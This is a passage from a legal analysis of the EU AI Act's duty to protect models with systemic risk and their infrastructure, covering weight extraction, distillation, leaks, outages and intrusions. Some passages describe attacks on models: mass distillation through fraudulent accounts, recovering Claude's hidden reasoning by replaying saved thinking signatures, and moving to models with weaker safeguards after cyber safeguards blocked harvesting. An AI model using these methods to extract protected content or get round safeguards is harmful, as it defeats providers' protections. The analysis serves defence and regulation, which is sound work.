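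This should still count as a cybersecurity matter, because some of the weights were confidential and an outsider could obtain them against the provider's wishes. Using a valid account and permitted settings would not change that, since attacks on websites often consist of valid-looking requests that make a server reveal too much. Under Appendix 4.3 of the Code, providers are to review interfaces for data leakage and harden them against the extraction of parameters, which fits this case well. Whether the provider breached its duty is a separate question. Losing 0.4% of the weights to a new method creates hardly any systemic risk, but a provider that left the gap open after a warning would be in a weaker position, particularly if someone found a way to reach further layers.

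### The distillation dispute

In distillation, a developer gives a stronger model, the teacher, many tasks, saves its answers and trains a student model to produce similar ones. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts. This process doesn't recover any of the teacher's weights. Machine-learning researchers distinguish attacks meant to copy a model's behavior on every input (fidelity) from those meant only to match its performance in some area (accuracy). Distillation is usually meant to achieve accuracy.

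Researchers have long described this as theft too. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes the copying of embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can search them. The researchers paid for access to models from OpenAI and Cohere, trained "thief models" on the outputs and found that these mimicked the originals accurately at low cost.

The practice became a diplomatic dispute in 2026. On 23 February, the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of harvesting the capabilities of its model Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they had generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with over 13 million from MiniMax, over 3.4 million from Moonshot AI and over 150,000 from DeepSeek. That averages roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could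 produce legitimately, so the campaigns were visible mainly from patterns across accounts. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent traffic at coordinated times.

Anthropic later reported much larger numbers. It told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, as Lawfare reported. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributed campaigns to seven Chinese companies:

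| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The report gave no comparable figures for the other two, SenseTime and MiniMax. SenseTime had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax had apparently set up a shell company to collect such records by reselling access to American models.

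Also in September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a cybersecurity advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and alleged that they had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report finding that much of China's apparent progress in AI depended on capabilities extracted from American models.

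China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had also defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. They are right that the technique is standard. Anthropic calls it "widely used and legitimate", and AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The US agencies also accept that distillation is legitimate, but they object to the scale, the concealment and the breach of the American companies' terms of use.

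The published figures leave much uncertain, because they count exchanges, and an exchange isn't necessarily useful for training. Some of the traffic was questions from Moonshot's own customers, which the company had secretly passed to Claude. Anthropic also has its own interests, because it competes with these companies and supports controls on chip exports to China. Fudan University (2026) pointed out in a memo that Anthropic's February announcement had made the matter one of national security and used it to justify those controls. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* described the benefits of distillation as "very jagged", meaning large for skills that a company has no good way to train on its own and smaller for others. It also described most distillation as fairly benign.

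Distillation can still transfer a lot of a model's ability. Anthropic trained a student model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, the working it writes out before answering. The student scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, according to Xu (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. When trained on only summaries of the reasoning, it scored 71.8%. This explains why several of the campaigns targeted the reasoning and why Anthropic put so much effort into hiding it. Early evidence suggested that Anthropic's new defences had cut the amount of data harvested by around 90 to 99 percent, according to its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026).

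### Is distillation model theft?

The simplest objection to calling distillation theft is that nobody takes the weights. After the largest campaign in the table, Anthropic's weights hadn't moved or changed, and nobody outside had read them. The student model has its own weights, possibly in a different number and arrangement. Distillation doesn't obviously compromise any of the four properties that EU cybersecurity law protects.

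The Code's glossary mostly supports this objection. It defines the exfiltration of model weights as access to or transfer of "weights or associated assets" from "their secure storage" by an unauthorised actor or by the model itself. The Code doesn't define "associated assets", but the term most naturally covers things a provider keeps with the weights that someone would need to run the model or continue training it, such as configuration files and intermediate versions. A model's answers don't fit, because the provider deliberately sends them to users.

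Extracting a model's hidden reasoning is harder to classify. Claude's API returned a "thinking signature" instead of the raw reasoning, a reference that let the system look up the reasoning in later requests. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had saved these signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. Because Anthropic had deliberately withheld that text, this looks like a breach of confidentiality and, in ordinary usage, a cybersecurity incident. It still isn't theft of the model, because a record of how Claude handled one request isn't part of Claude. Whether a duty to protect "the model" applies therefore depends on how much that phrase covers beyond the weights.

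One argument for calling distillation theft is that its consequences are similar to those of stealing weights. As with stolen weights, the provider can't recall a student model, see how people use it or attach filters to it. Refusals and other safeguards don't automatically transfer to the student. According to Anthropic, a student can also gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the harvested exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning ability carries over. If the student's developer then publishes the weights, anyone can use those capabilities. This is much the same systemic risk that makes the theft of weights a public concern.

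Another argument rests on the wording of Recital 115, which refers to "model theft", without mentioning weights at that point, and separately to "unauthorised access". The distillers used fake identities, stolen credit cards and API keys stolen from legitimate customers. Using a model with a stolen key is unauthorised access in the ordinary sense of the term.

This argument is weaker than it seems, because a stolen API key lets its holder do only what any paying customer can do, whereas a stolen engineer's login may give access to the stored weights. If unauthorised access to the chat service were enough, Article 55(1)(d) would also cover someone who used a parent's subscription without asking. Commitment 6 does cover unauthorised access, but the detailed measures in Appendices 4.2 and 4.3 are about access to parameters.

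The argument from consequences is better, but point (b) can address the spread of capabilities without safeguards even if point (d) does not cover distillation. The defences against distillation also look more like safety mitigations than like protection for stored weights. The US agencies advised companies to detect suspicious accounts and prompts, share intelligence and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and altering answers is not a way to protect stored weights.

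The safeguards that keep criminals from using a model's dangerous skills also make it harder for competitors to copy those skills through distillation. In one of the campaigns, Zhipu tried to distil the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up after the model's cyber safeguards degraded the results. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and another company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

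Distillation through the normal interface is probably not model theft within the meaning of the cybersecurity duty, even though its effects resemble those of theft. The attack by Carlini and colleagues does count as model theft because it obtained actual weights, although it did far less damage. Which duty applies doesn't depend on how serious the harm is.

### Broken contracts and lost secrets

Much of the argument over distillation is about wrongs to the provider. If the terms of use forbid training a competing model, a customer who does so breaches a contract, and the provider can close the account or sue. But the provider owes the cybersecurity duty and the Commission enforces it, so a customer's breach of contract doesn't show that the provider failed in that duty. If it did, a provider could expand its own obligations under EU law by writing stricter terms of use, and a competitor that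 allowed distillation would have no duty to prevent it.

Trade secret law is also separate from Article 55. Under the EU's 2016 directive, information qualifies as a trade secret if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Unpublished weights will normally qualify, but so will many things that have little to do with systemic risk, such as a price list or plans for a new data centre, and losing those doesn't breach Article 55(1)(d). Conversely, a provider that leaves its weights on an unprotected server has a compliance problem under that article even if nobody finds them and they remain secret.

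The two kinds of wrong can also occur together. If a spy steals weights that the provider guarded carelessly, the provider is a victim but may also have to explain itself to the Commission. Distillation might require a similar explanation under point (b). Distillers are paying customers, and Xu reported that Anthropic said it had given up meaningful revenue, on trillions of tokens, by turning them away. A provider that noticed thousands of fake accounts harvesting its model's answers on virology, and kept selling to them for the revenue, would find it hard to argue that it was mitigating systemic risk.

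## Accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and deliberate publication

A model's weights can also become public without any theft, through a leak, an unauthorised release or a deliberate publication. Strangers end up with the same file each time. What differs is who decided to let it out, and who made a mistake:

- Leak: nobody decided. An engineer makes a storage folder public without noticing that it contains the weights.
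- Unauthorised release: someone decided who had no authority to do so. A researcher posts the weights because he believes that science should be open.
- Publication: the provider decided, through whoever has the authority to decide for it. The decision may be a bad one, but nobody acted by accident or without permission.

Someone who means to publish a small test model but uploads a large one by mistake has accidentally leaked the large model, because they never decided to publish it. If they upload the right model but forget to ask for approval, they have made an unauthorised release, because they meant to publish that model but did not have permission.

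### Accidents count as insider threats

Commitment 6 of the Code names unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and theft, but not leaks. However, the glossary of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* counts accidental leaks as insider threats, alongside "hostile operations". An accidental leak isn't hostile, so the glossary presumably includes it to make sure that signatories guard against it.

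Most of the measures that Appendix 4.4 lists against insiders do little to prevent accidents. A careless engineer can pass a background check, and sandboxes are meant to confine models. The controls that help with accidents are among those listed against theft, such as encryption and alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device. If an encrypted file ends up in a public folder, strangers can't use it without the key.

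Several recent accidents happened when staff uploaded material to public websites, and Appendix 4 doesn't list any check on such uploads. Requiring a second person to approve them would probably prevent more leaks than another round of background checks. The Code arguably requires something like this already, because Measure 6.2 calls for appropriate mitigations to meet the Security Goal, "including" those in Appendix 4, and the glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, not a complete list.

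The Code's reporting rules also don't clearly cover leaks. Measure 9.3 gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including the exfiltration of weights. A leak may not count as exfiltration if an authorised engineer moved the weights to a public folder and a stranger downloaded them from there. But exfiltration is only one example of a serious breach, and a public leak of dangerous weights is serious by any ordinary standard.

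### Weights that reached the public

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, and let researchers download them after approving each applicant. Within weeks, someone posted a link to the models on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through file-sharing networks, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Meta said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended how it had released the models. Whoever made this unauthorised release had probably received the weights from an approved researcher or got through the approval process themselves.

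In a letter to Meta's chief executive, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have known the model would spread, given its "seemingly minimal protections". They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered offering access through an API or its own restricted environment. These questions would also be sensible under Article 55, because a provider that hands out complete copies of a model depends on every recipient being honest and careful.

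The duty would not have covered LLaMA, even if the AI Act had applied in 2023. The largest version was trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb took about 5.5 × 10^23 operations, roughly an eighteenth of the threshold. The duty would cover a model above the threshold that a provider shared in the same way today. Appendices 4.2 and 4.3 of the Code protect only "unreleased" weights, and the Code doesn't define the word. The provider might argue that it released the weights when it shared them with researchers, but Commitment 6 applies until the weights are public, and weights shared only with approved researchers are not public. The provider would therefore have to keep a register of every device that stores the weights, which is hard once outsiders have downloaded them.

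The French company Mistral lost control of a model through a customer. In late January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, chief executive Arthur Mensch confirmed that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old Mistral model. The copy was quantised, meaning its weights were rounded to take up less space, and it had a watermark, a hidden mark that can help to trace a copy. Mensch didn't demand its removal, but commented that the poster "might consider attribution".

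The release was unauthorised despite his relaxed response, since nobody at Mistral had agreed to it beforehand. His response does suggest that Mistral thought little was at stake. With 70 billion weights, the model would have needed about 24 trillion tokens of training text to reach the threshold, which is implausible for a start-up in 2023. For a model above the threshold, the duty would cover such a release even though the customer had obtained the weights legitimately. Rounding the weights would make no difference in principle, because the Code treats different versions as the same model. A watermark may help the provider identify who leaked the file, but it can't undo the leak.

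In April 2024, a Microsoft research group in Beijing published a model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew it within hours, saying that they had "accidentally missed" a safety test. Company policy required approval from Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board before publication, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*, which summarises a report by The Information. Several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it elsewhere, as 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported. This was an unauthorised release rather than a leak, because the researchers intended to publish the weights. If a model above the threshold were released this way, the duty would cover it. Most controls against theft would not help, because the researchers were allowed to handle the weights. The provider would need a technical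 lock that stops anyone from uploading weights before the board has approved.

### Leaks of other things

Several well-known incidents since late 2025 apparently didn't expose the weights of any frontier model. In December 2025, an Nvidia employee accidentally uploaded a parent folder to Hugging Face. Someone noticed, and people on Reddit learned of the Nemotron 3 Nano model before its official release, according to Winkler in *Innovative and almost completely open-source*. This was a leak, but Nvidia was about to publish the model anyway. If the folder had contained the weights of a secret frontier model, the same mistake would have been the kind of accident that Recital 115 mentions.

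In March 2026, Anthropic left nearly 3,000 unpublished files in a public data store, including a draft blog post about Claude Mythos, a model it had not yet announced. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's publishing software made files public by default. The cybersecurity duty doesn't cover this leak, because the post only described the model and didn't give anyone the means to run it.

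Days later, Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. Developers copied it across the code-sharing site GitHub within hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Anthropic called the leak "human error, not a security breach", but that distinction doesn't work under Article 55, because human error causes accidental leakage.

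A better reason to think that the duty didn't cover the Claude Code leak is that the leak exposed software around the model, not the model itself. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, reported that the code was for the "harness", which gives the model instructions for using other tools and contains some of its guardrails. No weights leaked. The Code's safety and security chapter applies to models and not to the AI systems that companies build around them, although signatories should consider those systems when they assess risks.

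The answer would change if the code had contained a password for the weight store, because protecting that password is part of protecting the model. Roy Paz, a security researcher, warned that the code could reveal internal interfaces and help people get around safeguards, but those risks are less closely connected to protecting the model. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025. A regulator could reasonably ask whether a company that repeats a release mistake would catch the same mistake if it involved weights.

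A case from April 2026 is closer to the Article 55 duty. Members of a private Discord group had reportedly been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced it, although the company had limited access to about 40 organisations. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one member was an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location using information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment.

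The group apparently used the model without obtaining its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access. But the cybersecurity duty probably covers the incident, because Recital 115 and Commitment 6 both mention unauthorised access. It is also more serious than using a parent's subscription, because the public couldn't buy access to this model. The risk-mitigation duty is relevant too, because the Code counts limiting a model to vetted users as a safety mitigation.

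### A host or an evaluator loses the weights

Suppose a provider licenses a cloud company to run its closed model for hospitals on servers in Frankfurt. While moving data to new machines, a technician leaves a readable copy of the weights in a publicly accessible folder for a weekend, and strangers download it.

Article 55 places the duty on the provider, not on the cloud company that hosts the model. The provider isn't automatically liable for a mistake by the host's technician, because it only has to ensure adequate protection. Whether it did so depends on the precautions it took beforehand. It could have inspected the host's security, forbidden extra copies and used confidential computing so that the technician never had a readable file. It would be in a weak position if it merely sent the model file and relied on a contract. The contract might make the host pay for the damage, but it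 can't transfer the provider's duty to the host.

Outside evaluators who test the model for dangerous abilities pose a harder problem, because good testing may need deep access. Under Appendix 3.4 of the Code, evaluators should receive adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the model's internal calculations and to the version with the fewest safeguards. If that version leaked, whoever obtained it would not need to train out its refusals. The Code therefore requires evaluators to have appropriate information security, and requires signatories to consider the risks of deeper access.

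However, the Code does not require the provider to hand over the weights file. An evaluator can study the model's internal calculations through a connection to the provider's machines, so a careless evaluator might leak the test results but not the weights. A provider that sends out complete copies when a connection would be enough takes much the same risk as Meta did with LLaMA.

### Unauthorised by whom?

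The Mistral release was clearly unauthorised, because the company hadn't agreed to it. The WizardLM-2 release is a less clear case. Microsoft's own researchers published the model as part of their work, and an outsider would have taken it for an official release. It was unauthorised only because the researchers didn't have the safety board's approval, which an internal rule required.

"Unauthorised" could mean without the provider's permission, without legal permission, or against the provider's own decision about risk. The first reading is the most natural, because Recital 115 lists unauthorised releases in the same sentence as leaks and theft, which happen without the provider's consent. The provisional text of early 2024 had "unsanctioned releases", which also suggests that someone had not approved the release.

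Reading "unauthorised" as "without legal permission" makes less sense, because the AI Act has no licensing system for models. A provider has to notify the Commission, but doesn't have to wait for approval. If "unauthorised" meant "in breach of the Act", every release that broke the risk-mitigation duty would also break the cybersecurity duty. The nearest thing to a legal prohibition is Article 93, which lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that ignored such a request could be fined for that alone, so "unauthorised" doesn't need to cover that case.

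A provider's own risk decision can affect whether a release is authorised. Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, signatories proceed with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If a safety committee finds the risk of publishing the weights unacceptable and the chief executive publishes them anyway, whether the release is authorised depends on the company's rules. If the chief executive has the final say, the release is authorised, although it breaks the commitment. If the committee has a veto, the release is unauthorised, because the chief executive had no more authority to publish than the researchers in Beijing. The Code's glossary lists senior management as a possible insider threat.

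This does not reward companies for having no internal rules, because a provider that lets any engineer publish the weights has not adequately protected them, even if publishing them breaks no rule.

### Publishing against one's own risk assessment

Suppose a provider's tests show that its model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, and that others could easily remove its safeguards. The board decides that the publicity is worth the risk, everyone else with authority agrees, and the provider publishes the weights. This would clearly breach the risk-mitigation duty, but it is less clear that it would also breach the cybersecurity duty.

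The Article 55 duty arguably covers deliberate publication, because the provider must ensure protection for the model and publishing the weights gives up most of that protection. Publication can also do more harm than theft, since a spy who steals the weights may not share them.

But this argument would apply equally to a provider whose tests found no serious danger, which would mean that nobody could lawfully publish the weights of any model with systemic risk. The Act contains no such ban, and under the Commission's guidance Article 55 can apply to open-source models. If only publications with an unacceptable risk counted as breaches, the assessment under point (b) would decide every case and point (d) would add nothing.

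The ordinary meaning of cybersecurity also counts against finding a breach of the cybersecurity duty, because reading the weights does not breach their confidentiality if the provider has given everyone permission. Measure 5.1 of the Code lists initially keeping the weights off public download sites as an example of a safety mitigation. The board's decision therefore most likely breaches only the risk-mitigation duty.

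### When the Code's security measures end

Under Commitment 6 of the Code, signatories maintain their security mitigations until the weights "are made publicly available for download or securely deleted". Article 55 contains no such end point. The words "if appropriate" in Recital 115 give some support for one, but only where further protection would be pointless.

The Code's end point is easy to accept for deletion, provided that no forgotten backup remains. After publication, however, the official download still needs protection against tampering. The provider often also runs the published model for customers on its own servers, where an intruder could alter it. Both the model and its physical infrastructure still exist, so Article 55 still requires adequate protection for them. The Code's end point is a sensible limit on measures that keep weights secret, but the article doesn't support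 it as a limit on the whole duty.

The wording also leaves open who has to make the weights available. LLaMA's weights were available to anyone with the 4chan link, although Meta hadn't published them. Read literally, the wording would therefore free a careless provider from Commitment 6 once its model's weights leaked. This is partly reasonable, since nobody can make a public file secret again, and ending the commitment wouldn't excuse the earlier failure. But the exemption should apply only to the leaked version, because a later version, or one without safeguards, may still be secret and worth stealing.

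### The exemption for weaker models

Commitment 6 also exempts a model entirely if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains little from stealing a model when a better one is free. The word "adequate" in Article 55 partly supports this exemption, because protection can be lighter where a theft would add little risk.

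The existence of a better open model doesn't justify dropping protection altogether. Suppose a closed model with 100 million users is slightly weaker than the best open one. Stealing it might be pointless, but tampering with it could harm all those users. A provider that relied on the Code's exemption and left such a model unprotected could therefore follow the Code and still breach Article 55.

"Inferior" is also vague. A closed model might be worse than an open one at mathematics and programming but better at virology, so a thief would still have a reason to steal it. Elsewhere, the Code requires a signatory to compare benchmark scores before treating a model as similarly safe to an older one. The comparison must cover both general abilities and those relevant to the particular risk, and allow a margin for uncertainty. Commitment 6 has no such test, but signatories have agreed to interpret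 the whole chapter in light of its objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. On that basis, a model should be exempt only if a single open model is better in every ability that matters to a systemic risk.

The exemption covers more models whenever someone publishes a stronger one. Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, according to Matuschak's *LLaMa*, which is well above the threshold. It ranked second of 67 models on an overall index of capabilities when Meta published it in July 2024, and has since fallen to 169th of 248, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B*. If the Code had applied in 2024 and a single overall score had determined which models were exempt, publishing Llama 3.1 405B would have exempted nearly every other model on the list. It would now exempt only about the weakest third, but newer open models have replaced it as the comparison.

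Those newer models are close to the frontier. *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (CBS News) reports that, according to researchers, China's open-weight models are closing the gap with American ones. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes George Kurtz, head of the security company CrowdStrike, who called open-weight models "almost as good as frontier models" in November 2026. Kurtz sells protection against attacks, so he has a reason to stress the danger. But if open models are even six months behind, a closed model could fall outside Commitment 6 about six months after its release.

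A leak could have the same effect, since the exemption requires only that people can download the better model, even if its provider never agreed to release it. If the weights of the world's most capable model leaked, the providers of all weaker models could claim the exemption. Thieves would have less reason to steal the weaker models' weights, but customers would still need those models to be free from tampering, and Article 55 would still require providers to protect the models.

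## Attacks on infrastructure and tampering with the model

An attacker can disable the machines that run a model, or alter the model so that it behaves differently for everyone who uses it, while the weights stay secret. Most of the measures in the Code's Appendix 4 exist to keep weights secret, so these attacks raise the question of whether the cybersecurity duty goes further than the Code does.

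### What counts as physical infrastructure

The Act doesn't define the "physical infrastructure" of a model. On the narrowest reading, it is the servers that train, store and run the model. A wider reading adds the buildings, their power supply and their cooling. The widest covers the provider's whole network, including laptops in the sales department.

"Physical infrastructure of the model" most naturally covers the hardware that trains, stores or runs the model, plus the on-site equipment that keeps this hardware working. That includes power and cooling equipment, because servers shut down without power and overheat without cooling. A backup generator in the data centre's yard would count, but the public power station probably wouldn't, since it serves a whole region and the provider doesn't control it. The phrase doesn't cover a payroll program, which isn't physical, or a sales laptop,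 which isn't infrastructure "of the model" unless it stores the weights.

Article 55 applies whether or not the provider owns the infrastructure, because it refers to the model's infrastructure rather than the provider's. A rented server that holds the model is covered until the provider has moved the weights elsewhere and wiped the drives.

The main physical control in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is point 6 of Appendix 4.2, which aims to prevent unauthorised physical access to systems that host the weights. Signatories restrict access to data centres and "other sensitive working environments" to the people who need it, and regularly inspect them for people or devices that don't belong there. An inspection might find a small device that a technician carried past the door guard in his pocket and plugged in behind a server rack. Appendix 4.5 adds red-teaming, in which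 testers try to get past the controls.

It is less clear whether point 6 would cover the recording device that an OpenAI engineer is accused of hiding in a conference room. The room might be a sensitive working environment, but the stated aim is to protect systems that host weights, and conference rooms rarely contain such systems.

Point 6 also helps against sabotage such as pulling out cables, but only as a side effect. Appendix 4 has no measures on fire, flooding, backup power or attacks from outside the site's perimeter.

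### When an attack takes the model offline

Article 55 mentions physical infrastructure, which is some evidence that the duty covers more than secrecy. The servers aren't secret, and protecting a machine normally includes keeping it working. The general EU definition of a secure system also includes availability. A provider could reply that the legislators mentioned infrastructure only to make clear that locks and guards count as cybersecurity, but together the two arguments favour the wider reading.

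In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, a large number of machines send so much traffic to a service that real customers can't get through. OpenAI blamed such an attack for an outage of ChatGPT and its API on 8 November 2023, according to SecurityWeek's *Major ChatGPT Outage Caused by DDoS Attack*, and a group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility. *Cyberattack Strikes OpenAI* put the length of the ChatGPT outage at about 90 minutes. This was an ordinary cyberattack, and Recital 115 lists cyberattacks, so the duty would cover an attack like this on a model with systemic risk. The provider wouldn't necessarily be in breach, because a service can go down for an hour and a half despite reasonable defences.

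OpenAI had a longer outage in July 2026 that involved no attacker. According to OpenAI, a network maintenance failure at an infrastructure provider disrupted traffic in one region, and some users had trouble for almost seven hours. After an initial recovery, the provider's automated defences against DDoS attacks caused a second wave of disruption.

Outages like this are common. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* reports that high-disruption days on AI platforms rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and attributes the disruptions to rapid growth, failures at cloud providers and complex agent workflows. Under EU law a cyber threat can be accidental, so such failures aren't automatically outside the duty. But if every outage raised a question under Article 55, the article would become a rule on service quality. It requires protection, which means sensible precautions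 rather than a guarantee that the service will always work.

### Drone strikes on data centres

Availability faced a more extreme test in March 2026, when Iranian drones struck two data centres of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), in the United Arab Emirates during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. Another drone landed close to an AWS data centre in Bahrain. It was the first time military action had disrupted a major US technology company's data centre, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and the water used to fight fires caused further damage.

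AWS divides each of its regions into at least three separate zones, so that others can take over when one fails. However, the zones in a region are all within 100 kilometres of each other (Chan, 2026, *Iran’s revenge*). In Bahrain, a second zone went down in April, which took the whole region offline. In September, AWS announced that it couldn't recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain had exceeded what AWS's backup design could withstand. Most customers in both countries had already moved elsewhere.

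The evidence that the strikes affected a frontier model is thin. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the US military ran an unclassified version of Claude on AWS but didn't disclose whether the strikes had affected its operations. Feng argued in *Claude's Global Outage* that the drones probably didn't cause Claude's worldwide outage on 2 March, contrary to a story that spread quickly, because the login and web pages failed while the API stayed largely available.

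If a provider served its European customers only from servers in Bahrain, those servers and their building would be physical infrastructure of the model. The EU definition of a cyber threat includes any event that could damage network and information systems, so the Article 55 duty plausibly covers protection against drone attacks on them.

Data centres have guards, fences and cameras to keep out intruders, but nobody could reasonably expect a model provider to operate air defences as well. It could, however, keep an encrypted copy of the weights in another region and arrange for spare computing capacity there. After March 2026, a provider with all its servers in a war zone and no such backup would find it hard to call its protection adequate.

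A backup copy gives thieves another target, so the backup site needs the same controls as the main one, and the provider has to enter it in the registry that Appendix 4.2 requires. A strike can also lead to theft, for example if someone steals drives from a damaged building after the guards have left, and encryption would then matter more than physical barriers.

If a strike destroyed the only copy of the weights, the provider would lose an enormous investment, but nobody could misuse the model any more. Theft creates a far greater risk of misuse than destruction does, so it is reasonable to read "adequate" as requiring stronger protection against theft than against outages.

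### Can an outage be a systemic risk?

Article 55(1)(d) applies only to models "with systemic risk", but it doesn't limit the protection they need to systemic risks. However, Recital 115 refers to systemic risks when it lists the threats, and so does Commitment 6. An outage can easily have a significant impact on the Union market if enough companies depend on the model. The impact also spreads along the value chain, because products built on the model may stop working when the model does.

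The harder requirement to meet in Article 3(65) is that the risk must be specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Companies suffer similar losses when a payment network fails, which suggests that the harm comes from depending on one supplier and has little to do with advanced AI. But customers may depend on the model because it is so capable. A hospital that uses a frontier model to sort urgent cases at night may not be able to switch to a weaker one at short notice.

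A customer could often switch to a rival model of similar quality, but not always. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down at once, which *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) described as unusual.

The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Loss of service isn't one of them, but signatories also have to look for other risks, and the Code's examples include risks to critical sectors and to economic security. The Code also lists a "lack of appropriate infrastructure security" as a possible source of systemic risk. An attack that disabled a model that electricity grid operators in several countries relied on might be a systemic risk, though a 90-minute chatbot outage plainly is not.

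Other EU laws deal with continuity of service more directly. NIS2 applies to cloud and data-centre operators, among others, and requires them to plan for backups, disaster recovery and crisis management. It doesn't list AI model providers as a separate sector, but a provider that sells access to its model over the internet may count as a cloud provider. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive applies to organisations that member states identify as critical, such as power and water companies, and covers hazards like sabotage and natural disasters.

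Article 55 contains no exception for matters that NIS2 covers, such as availability, and a cloud company's duties under NIS2 don't replace the model provider's own. The overlap adds little work in practice. A provider can use its host's continuity plans as part of its evidence of adequate protection, though those plans don't create a presumption of conformity. For most models, ordinary defences against traffic floods and a tested backup in another region should be enough.

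### The Cathedral intrusion

The machines in the Bahrain example were plainly part of a model's infrastructure. In October 2026, intruders got into Anthropic's ordinary business systems, which are much less clearly part of that infrastructure.

Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former members of DOGE, the US government's efficiency office, announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, HR and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The agents exploited flaws in third-party business software that Anthropic used. They reached meeting notes, salaries, job offer details and Slack messages in which staff discussed advanced AI models, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report relaying the Washington Post's account.

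Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had accessed limited parts of these systems, including business contact details for some customers and partners and basic user account records. It said they hadn't reached customers' conversations with its models, the code of its AI systems or any weights. According to Anthropic, Cathedral had first tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software but failed. Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day.

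The two companies disagree about the intrusion. Cathedral's draft report described a serious gap between new attack capabilities and the defences around some of America's most sensitive technology. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking some rules of its bug bounty programme (which pays outsiders for finding flaws) and failing to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with good research practice. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Washington Post's invitation. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, but added that many companies struggle with this.

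Cathedral sells AI security tools, so it benefits from alarming results, while Anthropic has an interest in playing them down. Neither company's account suggests that the intruders obtained model weights.

On those facts, the cybersecurity duty probably doesn't cover the loss of the data itself. Salaries and customer contacts aren't part of the model or its physical infrastructure, and data protection law already deals with personal details. The Slack messages are more closely related to the model, but messages that only discuss a model don't let anyone run it.

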